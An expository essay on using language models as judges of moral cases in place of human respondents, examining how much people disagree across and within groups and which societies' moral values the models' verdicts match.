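# Whose Moral Intuitions a Language-Model Judge Represents

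## Using a language model in place of people to test moral principles

A moral principle is a general rule about which acts are right and which are wrong. Philosophers test a principle by applying it to particular cases. If the principle permits an act that people judge wrong, or forbids one they judge permissible, the case is a counterexample, and the philosopher has to revise the principle or reject the judgment. The people judging the cases used to be the philosopher's colleagues and students, and later hundreds of volunteers in psychology studies. Now researchers can use a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to produce more of it. A language-model judge is a model that a researcher asks for a moral verdict on a described case in place of human respondents. It is quick and cheap to use. But people disagree about moral cases, both within and between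 countries, and a model tends to give one answer, so anyone who relies on such a judge needs to know whose views that answer represents.

### Principles and cases

Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, trace the method of testing principles by counterexample to the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus proposes that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks him to consider a friend who lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. Cephalus's definition implies that returning the weapon is just, but hardly anyone thinks it is. The objection relies mostly on the listener's intuition, because Socrates gives no further argument. A listener who felt that debts must always be repaid would keep the definition.

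A clash between a principle and a judgment about a case does not settle which is mistaken. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls proposed putting many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how he later amended the idea, because widely shared judgments can be prejudices. Principles and judgments may each be used to correct the other, a process philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A counterexample is therefore evidence against a principle, and the evidence is stronger when more people share the verdict.

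The principle that *an act that harms no one is not wrong* applies only to acts that harm no one, so a counterexample must be a harmless act that people still call wrong. Psychologists' best-known candidate is a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. Another, invented for illustration, is a man who keeps his late father's ashes in a sealed jar and uses the jar as a doorstop, without anyone else ever finding out. A defender of the principle can reply that the man's act isn't wrong, or that it does harm someone, perhaps the father.

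### The automated search

With a language-model judge, a computer can hunt for such cases by itself. The loop runs like this:

1. A generator, usually another language model, writes a case. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) contains a typical prompt for this step. It asks for a short, realistic dilemma that probes given moral principles, with conflicting interests and no obviously correct answer.
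2. The program applies the principle. For the no-harm principle this means deciding whether the act harms anyone. If it does, the case drops out; if it doesn't, the principle's verdict is "not wrong".
3. The judge reads the case, without the principle, and gives its own verdict.
4. The program scores the clash. A harmless act that the judge always calls wrong gets the top score of 1, and one that it never calls wrong gets 0.
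5. The program keeps the best scorers, has the generator write variations on them, and goes round again.

Telling the generator to avoid obvious answers steers it towards cases on which people might disagree. The process is cheap because no people take part in it. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) made 3,000 calls to five leading models in about an hour for about $30, or a cent per verdict.

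Drucker and Mahowald used a similar loop to refine definitions of words such as *friend* and *game*. One copy of a model proposes a counterexample to a definition, another revises the definition, and the process repeats. They then gave 60 of the counterexamples to five human raters (themselves and three philosophy graduate students) and to a model judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model accepted 60% as valid, while the people accepted 32% on average. The model disagreed with the human rater in 108 of the 300 individual comparisons, and in 96 of those it accepted a counterexample the person rejected. The people also disagreed among themselves, with any two agreeing on 57% to 78% of the items. Still, a researcher who relied on the model would have counted nearly twice as many valid counterexamples as the people did on average.

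### Putting the difference into symbols

Write *x* for a case and *h(x)* for the share of people who call the act in it wrong. Within a group *g*, say a country or an age band, the share is *h_g(x)*. The overall figure is an average of the group figures:

h(x) = Σ_g w_g · h_g(x)

where *w_g* is the fraction of the people asked who belong to group *g*. So *h(x)* has no value until somebody has decided whom to ask. Finally, *m(x)* is the share of the model's answers that call the act wrong, and the proxy gap is m(x) − h(x).

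Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that 90% of the first and 20% of the second condemn the man with the doorstop. Then *h(x)* is 0.55. If the model condemns him in 95% of its answers, the proxy gap is 0.40. But the gap is 0.05 for the first group alone and 0.75 for the second, so the model is a good stand-in for the first group and a very poor one for the second. The search loop uses only *m(x)*, so it cannot detect this difference.

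There are two ways to measure *m(x)*. One is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the answers. The answers can vary because a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*). With 500 answers, the standard error on *m(x)* is at most about 2 percentage points. The result depends heavily on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so *m(x)* can only be 0 or 1.

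The other way is to look at how the die is loaded instead of rolling it. Ask for a one-word answer to "Is this act wrong?" and read off the probabilities of the two answer tokens:

m(x) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Reading the token probabilities takes a single call. If the model answers immediately, the result should match repeated sampling at a temperature of 1. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the final probabilities depend on that one line of reasoning, and finding others requires repeated runs. Some companies also don't reveal token probabilities.

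*m(x)* does not measure the share of people who agree, so a value of 0.9 does not mean that one person in ten dissents. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, sampled each of 144 moral scenarios 500 times per model and compared the spread of answers with the ratings of 727 Americans. Repeated sampling was consistently among the weakest of the five methods they tried for recovering the human spread.

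### Where a model's verdicts come from

A base model is trained only to continue text, so it answers a moral question with whatever tends to follow such a question in its training text. An instruction-tuned model, which is what nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is using, is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Its verdicts therefore reflect both the people who wrote the text and the people whose preferences guided the later training, and neither group is a random sample of humanity.

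The human data are also skewed, because most psychology samples come from societies that researchers label WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). A model that matches human judgments in a typical study is therefore matching the judgments of people in those societies. For a wider comparison, researchers often use the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in over 100 societies. Respondents say whether acts such as divorce or cheating on taxes are justifiable, and their answers approximate *h_g(x)* for many countries. However, the survey describes each act in only a few words, without the circumstances that a counterexample usually depends on.

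### Why a model looked like a fair substitute

Delphi, a model built to predict moral judgments, was one of two early results that made the idea respectable. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. On examples it had not seen, it matched the human label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the general-purpose GPT-3. Most of the judgments came from crowd workers in the United States, and about 1.5 million derived from a single dataset. Of the 137 workers behind that dataset, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the US for at least ten years. Delphi's answers reflected this background. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, pointed out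 that such a model can at best mimic the population its data came from.

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 sixteen example scenarios with ratings and had it rate 464 more, taken from five published papers. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at r = .95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. In the data they could separate by participants' gender and age, the correlation stayed above .93 for each group. They called the finding an anecdote and warned that any one model can act as only a single participant.

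Both results are now dated, but the correlation has held up on scenarios of the same kind. In the 2026 study, Dillion and colleagues found correlations from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5, again with American raters. However, the correlation dropped sharply when Schröder and colleagues reworded some of the scenarios. Matching human answers on a curated list has also become the usual test. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models and found that such matching was the papers' main focus.

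### What a correlation of averages leaves out

A correlation like .95 uses one number per scenario from the human side, the mean. Two invented cases show what goes missing.

In the first case, a man borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking and returns it an hour later. On a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to +4 (extremely moral), everyone rates this −1. The second case is the jar of ashes, which half the people rate −3 and half rate +1, so the mean is also −1. A model that answers −1 to both matches the human averages, even though everyone rates the ladder case as immoral and only half rate the ashes case that way. If the model's −1 counts as "wrong" in both cases, the proxy gap is 0 for the ladder and 0.5 for the ashes.

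Suppose that the −3s all come from one region, North, and the +1s all from another, South. Suppose also that the regions agree on the ladder and 98 other scenarios, whose means have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A model that copies South exactly will correlate with South at 1 and with North at about .99, because one scenario in a hundred barely changes the correlation. Yet on the ashes it contradicts everyone in North. High correlations within each gender and age group are thus compatible with opposite verdicts on the cases that a search for counterexamples is likely to find.

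On 30 of the original scenarios, Schröder and colleagues found a correlation of .99 between people's ratings and GPT-4o-mini's, but the model's ratings varied much less. The standard deviation of the human ratings was above 1 point on every scenario, while that of the model's ten repeated answers was 0.26 or less on all but one scenario. For executing surrendering enemy troops, the human ratings had a standard deviation of 2.37, and the model's answer was −4 every time.

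A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's and still differ from their averages. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison, led by Matthew Grizzard, of two older OpenAI models with the mean ratings of 940 people. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human mean in 52 of 60 situations. This criticism applies somewhat less to newer models. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-5 was neither harsher nor more lenient than people overall, and they note that even two random halves of their human sample differ by 0.23 points per scenario. GPT-5's ratings were still typically off by about one point, so noise in the human averages doesn't explain all of the error.

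### Three different questions

Studies of "what models think" often conflate three questions a researcher might ask. In the case of the jar of ashes, she could ask the model whether the act is wrong. She could ask what share of adults in Poland would call it wrong. Or she could use persona prompting, telling the model that it is a sixty-year-old Catholic woman from Gdańsk and then asking whether the act is wrong.

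Asking the model for its own verdict gives *m(x)*, while asking it about Polish adults gives an estimate of *h_g(x)*. That estimate could be very accurate even where the model's own verdict is the opposite of the Polish one. The persona prompt gives only one simulated respondent. To estimate Polish opinion this way, the researcher has to repeat the exercise with many personas and hope that their answers vary as those of real Poles do.

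Dillion and colleagues collected all three kinds of answer in 2026, which makes their study unusually useful, but they used the term "repeated sampling" for two different questions. For the American scenarios, they asked the model for a moral rating 500 times. For a survey of family values in 32 countries, they told the model 500 times to answer as a randomly selected participant. Someone running the search loop asks only for the model's own verdict, so evidence that a model can estimate Polish opinion doesn't help them.

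## How far people disagree about moral cases, and what that does to a counterexample

Since around 1990, psychologists have asked people about the family that eats its dog, and the answers depend heavily on who is asked. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in three cities: Philadelphia, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south of Brazil, and Recife in its poor northeast. Half the people in each city were well off and half were poor. The well-off adults were university students. The researchers found the poorer adults outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, among the maids and gardeners who worked in students' homes in Porto Alegre, and at a night school in Recife.

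The adults heard five stories, each written to describe an offensive but harmless act. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son promises his dying mother to visit her grave every week, then doesn't. A family eats its dead dog. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it. After each story the interviewer asked whether the act was very wrong, a little wrong or perfectly OK, whether it hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother them, and whether somebody should stop or punish whoever did it. The last question described two foreign countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether either country had a bad custom. Someone who says yes thinks the act is wrong everywhere, not just against local habits.

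The table gives the adults' answers as percentages. Haidt and colleagues reported the plain "wrong" answers only as an average over the five stories, so the first column of figures covers all five and the other two cover the dog story.

| Group (30 adults each) | Five stories: wrong in any way | Dog: stop or punish | Dog: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer adults | 91 | 57 | 60 |
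| Recife, students | 63 | 40 | 13 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer adults | 78 | 50 | 60 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 59 | 33 | 17 |
| Philadelphia, poorer adults | 85 | 80 | 57 |
| Philadelphia, students | 40 | 10 | 7 |

In every city, most of the poorer adults thought that eating the dog was wrong everywhere, and fewer than one student in five agreed. With 30 people in a group, the standard error on a percentage can reach 9 points, so the differences between cities in the last column are too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between students and poorer adults is 43 to 50 points, which is far too large to be chance. Race doesn't explain it either, because the gap was nearly as wide in Porto Alegre, where everyone was white, as in Philadelphia, where the students were all white and the poorer adults all Black. Schooling, religion and the method of recruitment also varied, and the study can't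 separate their effects.

### For whom the dog is a counterexample

To use the dog story against the principle that harmless acts aren't wrong, a person has to think the meal was wrong even though it harmed nobody. This leaves room for an objection that the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues had raised against earlier research in India. Americans saw no harm in a widow eating fish, but people in Bhubaneswar believed fish would arouse her sexually and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. The two groups might have shared a morality and disagreed only about the consequences of eating fish.

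This is why the interviewers asked whether the act hurt anyone. A third of the adults named a possible victim in the dog story, usually the family, who might get ill. Haidt and colleagues then recalculated the averages for all five stories, keeping only answers from people who said that the act hurt nobody and that seeing it would bother them. The poorer adults still called the acts universally wrong 76% of the time in Recife, 79% in Porto Alegre and 60% in Philadelphia. The figures for the students were 33%, 28% and 10%. Beliefs about harm therefore don't account for the disagreement.

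A philosopher would probably reject the principle after testing it on the night-school class in Recife, but keep it after testing it on students at the University of Pennsylvania. Philosophers have mostly tested their principles on people like the Pennsylvania students. The story of the brother and sister is a poor test for anyone, since 59% of the adults thought it might harm somebody.

The students often didn't condemn stories that bothered them. Those in Philadelphia said that 65% of the stories would bother them, slightly more than the poorer adults of Recife did (61%), yet they called only 40% of the stories wrong in any way. Haidt and colleagues suggest that these students belong to a culture in which disgust doesn't justify condemning an act unless there is a victim. If that's right, they had already absorbed something close to the harm principle before the study, and their agreement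 with it is weaker evidence than it looks.

The result also depends on how the question is worded. The Philadelphia students called 40% of the stories wrong in some way, wanted to stop or punish the actor in 19%, and thought the act wrong everywhere in 14%. A search program that prompts a model with "Is this act wrong?" uses the wording that produces the most condemnation, and therefore the most counterexamples.

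### Disagreement between groups and within them

Across the six groups, 36% of the adults thought eating the dog was wrong everywhere and 64% did not. These shares are the story's verdict distribution. The more common verdict is the modal verdict, and the share of people who give it is the consensus level, here 0.64. For a yes-or-no question, the consensus level ranges from 0.5 (an even split) to 1. A case is contested if informed people disagree about it, either because the overall consensus level is low or because different groups have different modal verdicts. The dog story is contested for both reasons.

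An overall figure can hide very different situations. Imagine two countries, each half rural and half urban, whose people consider the man who uses his father's ashes as a doorstop. In the first country 95% of villagers and 5% of city dwellers condemn him. In the second, half of the villagers and half of the city dwellers do. The overall share *h(x)* is 0.5 in both. A standard formula splits the disagreement into two parts:

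h(1 − h) = Σ_g w_g · h_g(1 − h_g) + Σ_g w_g · (h_g − h)²

The left side is half the chance that two people picked at random disagree. The first sum is the average disagreement within groups, and the second is the disagreement due to differences between groups. In the first country, the within-group part is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the between-group part is 0.45² = 0.2025, so the difference between village and city accounts for 81% of the disagreement. In the second country, the between-group part is zero.

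If a philosopher uses the case as a counterexample, nearly every villager in the first country will accept it and hardly any city dweller will, so the philosopher can say for whom it works. In the second country, knowing where people live doesn't help predict who will accept it, and a model that always answers "wrong" would contradict half of each group.

For the dog story, the formula gives a total of about 0.23, of which about 0.055 is between the six groups. So even in a study known for its group differences, roughly three-quarters of the disagreement was among people of the same city and class. Poorer adults in Recife, for example, split 60 to 40.

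People also disagree in this way within a single online community. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. They measured controversy as the share of verdicts on the losing side, and the posts ranged from near unanimity to an even split. They deliberately picked extra divisive posts, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common such cases are. When the losing side was smaller than about 30%, the majority usually sounded more certain. Closer to an even split, either side could be the more certain one.

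### Cases in which somebody has to die

The harmless stories might be unusual, since whether such acts are a moral matter at all is part of what people disagree about. Nobody doubts that killing is a moral matter. The largest collection of judgments about it comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way somebody dies. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. (Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models.)

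The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an old one's. If every choice is between young and old, players spare the young about three times in four. This preference conflicts with the position of a German government commission on automated driving, which in 2017 ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. Most players would see a crash that kills either a child or a pensioner as a counterexample to that rule.

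Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries by their preferences into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America plus France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also favoured women and athletic people more. The more a country differed from the United States in the World Values Survey, the more its players' choices tended to differ from American ones (a correlation of 0.49).

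Individual traits, however, hardly mattered in the Moral Machine. Nearly half a million players reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed the direction of any preference. This looks like the opposite of what Haidt and colleagues found. One possible reason is that every option in the Moral Machine involves a death, so people who care only about harm can give the same answers as people who also care about purity or respect. The sample may also explain the difference, since it consisted of people who chose to play an internet game about driverless cars. Haidt and colleagues had warned that if students everywhere share a harm-based morality, studies of students will exaggerate how similar moral views are across the world. The same worry applies to the players.

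Trolley problems are closer to the cases philosophers use. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the side track leads back towards the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the boxcar. In Footbridge, the man can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge in front of the boxcar. Footbridge is a standard counterexample to the principle that one should always do whatever saves the most lives.

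Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put the three cases to 70,000 visitors to the same website. On average across countries, 81% endorsed the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Footbridge therefore works as a counterexample for only about half of these people, though a more typical sample would probably reject the sacrifice more often. Of the visitors who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, and other research has found that acceptance of the push has risen over recent decades.

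Support for sacrificing one person to save five varied a great deal between countries. Americans were much more willing to do it than people in China or Japan. But the United States is near the top of the Western range and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern one, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West. Support was higher where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing friends matters more where they are hard to replace.

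*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study by Bago and colleagues that found the same ordering in all 45 countries tested, with people more favourable to the sacrifice in Switch than in Footbridge. People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries all judged the killing less acceptable when it required physical force. In American research, force had seemed to matter more when the death was also a means of saving the others, as it is in Footbridge. Bago and colleagues clearly reproduced this in the West, but in their planned analysis the evidence from the East was inconclusive. That analysis excluded 81% of the 27,502 participants, mostly people who were confused, inattentive or already familiar with such dilemmas. The main effect of force remained when the researchers included everyone.

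People in different countries can share this ordering, however, and still disagree about a particular case. Suppose that 90%, 80% and 65% of people in one country endorse the sacrifice in Switch, Loop and Footbridge, and that 70%, 55% and 35% do in another. The order is the same, but most people in the first country endorse pushing the man and most in the second do not, so Footbridge is a counterexample for the majority in only one of the countries. Awad and colleagues take the common order as a sign of basic cognitive processes that all people share. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) objects that they gave no evidence for this inference. Even if they are right, people who share these processes can still reach different verdicts.

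### The dispute over demography

The difference between patterns and verdicts also comes up in a dispute in experimental philosophy, where researchers survey ordinary people about philosophers' cases. Knobe (2021) points to early studies, including one by Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), that seemed to find radically different intuitions in different demographic groups. That study was about knowledge, not morality, but the problem it raised was general. If a verdict depends on where the philosopher happened to grow up, it is hard to see why it should count as evidence.

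Joshua Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, argued in 2019 that later research supported the opposite conclusion. He cited 30 studies, with a total of 12,696 participants, in which effects found in one group repeatedly appeared in others. He accepted that some differences were real, but found the overall stability shocking given how abstruse many of the questions were. He suggested that the capacities behind such intuitions might be partly innate.

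In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They compiled a long table of studies that report differences by culture, gender, age, personality and academic discipline. Several of the studies concern moral dilemmas. In one survey of 3,000 people, Chinese respondents endorsed sacrifice less often than Americans or Russians in all three trolley cases. Knobe replied in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that the same studies also show surprising robustness, despite the statistically significant differences.

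Both sides can appeal to the same data in one of the table's entries, a web study of 8,778 people. Its title describes moral judgments as robust across gender, education, politics and religion, but Stich and Machery list it as evidence of a gender difference. With that many people in two equal groups, a gap of about two percentage points is statistically significant. Such a gap is real, but it changes the most common verdict only if opinion was almost evenly split.

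Someone testing a principle needs to know the share *h_g(x)* for the particular case and group, which researchers have measured for only a small number of cases. Knobe's kind of robustness is not enough. The trolley cases fully meet that standard, ranking in the same order in 42 countries, yet people around the world are still divided over Footbridge. A long list of significant differences is not enough either, because many of them may be too small to change which verdict is more common.

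### Whether a counterexample needs agreement

How much any of this matters depends on what makes a case a counterexample. Wide agreement is an obvious test, but it needs a threshold. If a case counts against a principle only when, say, 80% of every group consulted rejects the principle's verdict, the dog story easily fails. So does a story that Haidt and colleagues included as a clear moral violation, in which a girl pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. Of the adults, 89% wanted her stopped or punished, but only 72% thought the act wrong everywhere, and among the students in Recife only half did. A threshold of half of each group would count the swing story but not the dog story, but the idea of agreement gives no reason to choose exactly half.

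On this view, a contested case either doesn't count as evidence or counts against the principle for some groups and not others. Whether the second option makes sense depends on what principles are about. *Intuition and its critics* distinguishes philosophers who think they are analysing concepts in people's heads from those who are trying to understand something outside people's heads. If the harm principle describes a concept of wrongness, the night-school class and the students may have different concepts, and each group's counterexamples apply to its own. But if it describes what is really wrong, at most one group is right about the dog, and we can't find out which by counting how many people hold each view.

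Other philosophers would rely on experts instead of the public. They argue that people trained in ethics are better at noticing relevant details and ignoring irrelevant ones, much as a doctor reads an X-ray better than a patient does. A case that divides the public could then still be a good counterexample, as long as the experts agree about it. But a later operation can show who read the X-ray correctly, and ethics has no similar check. Experts may also differ from other people for reasons unrelated to skill. Stich and Machery's table includes a paper reporting that philosophers attribute knowledge differently from all other academics, which could be a result of training or of who becomes a philosopher. Philosophers were also all once university students, the unusual group in the dog study. When experts disagree, as the philosophy students who rated Drucker and Mahowald's machine-written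 counterexamples did, this view leaves the case undecided.

In reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and judgments to fit each other, so a first reaction to the dog story counts against the harm principle only if the person still holds it after weighing it against everything else they believe. The students who were disgusted by the stories but didn't condemn the actions in them may have already done some of this weighing, or they may have picked up the principle along with the rest of their education. We can't tell which from a survey, because it records only their answers.

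Learning that other people disagree could be part of the reflection. Chen and colleagues gave 2,159 people two of the Reddit conflicts each, asked for a verdict, and then showed some of them how the forum had split, without any arguments. After people saw the split, 15.9% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in a control group that didn't see it. Confidence rose in 25.9% of the judgments where it had room to, compared with 8.6% in the control group. So people do treat the opinions of others as relevant, though some of this may be conformity, and most judgments didn't weaken. A distribution of verdicts, whether from people or from a model, is only the starting point for reflection. Two people could reflect for as long as they liked and still reach different but consistent sets of beliefs, one condemning the family and the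 other not. The dog story would then be a lasting counterexample for the first person but never for the second.

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), reject an assumption behind the whole dispute, that philosophers normally use intuitions as evidence. On their view, philosophers give arguments for their verdicts about cases, and a counterexample is as good as the argument for it. Someone might argue, for instance, that the family owed the dog loyalty, that they still owed it after the dog died, and that disloyalty is wrong even if nobody suffers. If those premises are true, the harm principle is false, whatever the students in Philadelphia think. Disagreement would then be a reason to look at the argument again, but it would not disqualify the case.

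Premises need support too. A person who sees nothing wrong with eating the dog will probably also doubt that anyone can owe loyalty to a dead animal. The defender will need a further argument for that, and so on, until they have to accept some premise because it seems right. Cappelen and Deutsch can answer that every kind of inquiry runs out of arguments somewhere, and that this doesn't make physics a study of physicists' intuitions. On their view, a language model's bare verdict of "wrong" adds nothing to the case against a principle, even if it matches what most people would say. A good argument from the model would count for as much as the same argument from a philosopher.

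## Which societies' moral values the models match

When a language-model judge gives a single verdict on a contested case, the verdict matches the common view in some countries and conflicts with it in others. To find out which, researchers can give the model survey questions as though it were a respondent and see whose answers are closest to its own, or they can ask it to estimate what people in each country think and check the estimates against surveys. The first method tests a judge more directly, because a search for counterexamples uses the model's own verdicts, but most of the detailed work on morality uses the second.

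### The model as a survey respondent

Reports on new models used to compare them with "humans" in general. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which humans that meant. They gave OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey and compared its answers with those of people in each country. The greater a country's cultural distance from the United States, the less its people resembled GPT. The correlation was −.70, so cultural distance accounts for about half (.70² = .49) of the variation between countries in how much they resembled the model.

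Atari and colleagues also found that the models' answers to psychological measures were an outlier among the human data. GPT's answers were closer to those from WEIRD countries than to those from any others, but still set apart from them. A judge with GPT's values could therefore condemn an act that most Americans accept.

The models of 2023 are long out of date, but other releases show the same lean. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compared five versions of GPT, released between May 2020 and May 2024, with World Values Survey data and found that they leaned towards the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. More recently, *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that models' civic and moral judgments most closely match those of WEIRD countries.

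A model's lean towards a country doesn't show which of its people the model resembles. The students and the poorer adults whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed in Philadelphia disagreed sharply about a family eating its dead dog, and a model could match either group and still count as American.

### Estimating the values of 48 countries

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of moral values in particular, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. They had models estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would fill in a moral questionnaire, and compared the estimates with people's actual answers. Their co-author Mohammad Atari had also led *Which Humans?* and the development of the questionnaire.

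The questionnaire covers six values. Care is compassion for others, Equality is equal treatment and equal shares, and Proportionality is reward according to merit. Loyalty is solidarity with one's group, Authority is deference to leaders and traditions, and Purity is a concern with sanctity and avoiding degradation. In *The immorality of too much money*, which used the same questionnaire in 20 nations, people rated 36 statements from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well).

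Dolan (2026) describes the procedure in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The researchers reweighted data from 90,802 people so that each country's sample had the right mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for each estimate ten times, which produced 103,680 answers. One model answering 36 questions about 48 countries ten times gives 17,280 answers, so the total corresponds to six such runs. The researchers ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

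To see how far off a model was about a country, they calculated the Euclidean distance between its estimates and the human averages. If *a_k* is the model's estimate for value *k* and *b_k* is the human average, then

d = √( Σ_k (a_k − b_k)² )

with the sum running over the six values. Suppose that for one country a model puts Care 0.3 points too high, Authority 0.2 too high and Purity 0.1 too low, and gets the rest right. The distance is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.37. For a second country it puts Purity 0.5 too low, Loyalty 0.3 too low and Equality 0.2 too low, which gives about 0.62. Squaring removes the signs, so the distance shows the size of an error but not its direction, and the researchers had to look at the values individually for that.

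The models overestimated the overall moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate Care and Authority in Western countries. They underestimated Equality and Purity in most countries, especially in less Westernized regions. The models' estimates were furthest from people's actual values in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

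The error about Purity matters most for the cases studied in this field. Haidt and colleagues' stories about the dog, the chicken and the flag all describe victimless offences against purity or respect. A model that underestimates how much Moroccans care about purity will probably also underestimate how many of them would condemn the family for eating its dog. The study doesn't test this, because its questionnaire covers general values, not specific cases, and someone who says purity matters to them might still not condemn the family.

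Two further tests make it unlikely that the pattern comes from English prompts or from one questionnaire. For the first, Dolan reports, the researchers collected new data from 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language. They used translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and also prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations. The second test used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models' estimates for non-Western countries were again far off.

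The human data are less reliable than the number of participants suggests. People completed the main questionnaire online, and Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reported that when it first came out, its developers cautioned that their respondents were educated enough to complete an online survey. Reweighting by age and sex doesn't correct for schooling. In Brazil, Haidt and colleagues found that poorer adults condemned harmless offences much more often than students did. If the same holds in Nigeria or Morocco, a sample of the whole population would score higher on Purity than the online sample, and the models' true error would be larger than the study measured.

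People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In some places, respondents readily choose the top of the scale for almost anything, so part of what looks like stronger moral concern could be a habit of answering. The models' task was to predict the answers, including any effect of this habit, and they did it badly. But UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Zewail as saying that models portray these nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are", a stronger claim that requires the ratings to measure moral concern and not just a style of answering.

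Zewail also concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. That seems right for estimates of non-Western values from models like GPT-4o, but GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and people choosing a judge in late 2026 have much stronger options. The study also provides little direct evidence about a judge's own verdicts, since a model could be badly wrong about what Moroccans think and still happen to agree with them.

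### Correlations with surveys about particular acts

Other researchers have used survey questions that are closer to verdicts on cases. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) tested 20 models from 2020 to 2025 on two surveys. They used the World Values Survey's average answers from people in 55 countries on whether 19 things, such as divorce, suicide or taking a bribe, are justifiable. They also used eight questions about what is morally acceptable from a 2013 Pew Research Center poll of people in 39 countries.

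For each country and topic, the model first had to describe the main social norms there, then reason about whether the behaviour was acceptable in that culture, and finally give a score from −1 to +1. The researchers averaged five such answers. This again tests how well models can describe other people's morality. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, reached a correlation of .90 with the World Values Survey, and GPT-4o reached .89.

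Those figures are the best evidence in the models' favour, and they are a large improvement. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study led by the same researchers at Utrecht University, found correlations around zero for many older or smaller models, including −.05 for BLOOM, a large multilingual model. The more recent instruction-tuned models had correlations of about .5 to .7. Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation, since Dolly, which was also instruction-tuned, had a correlation of −.25.

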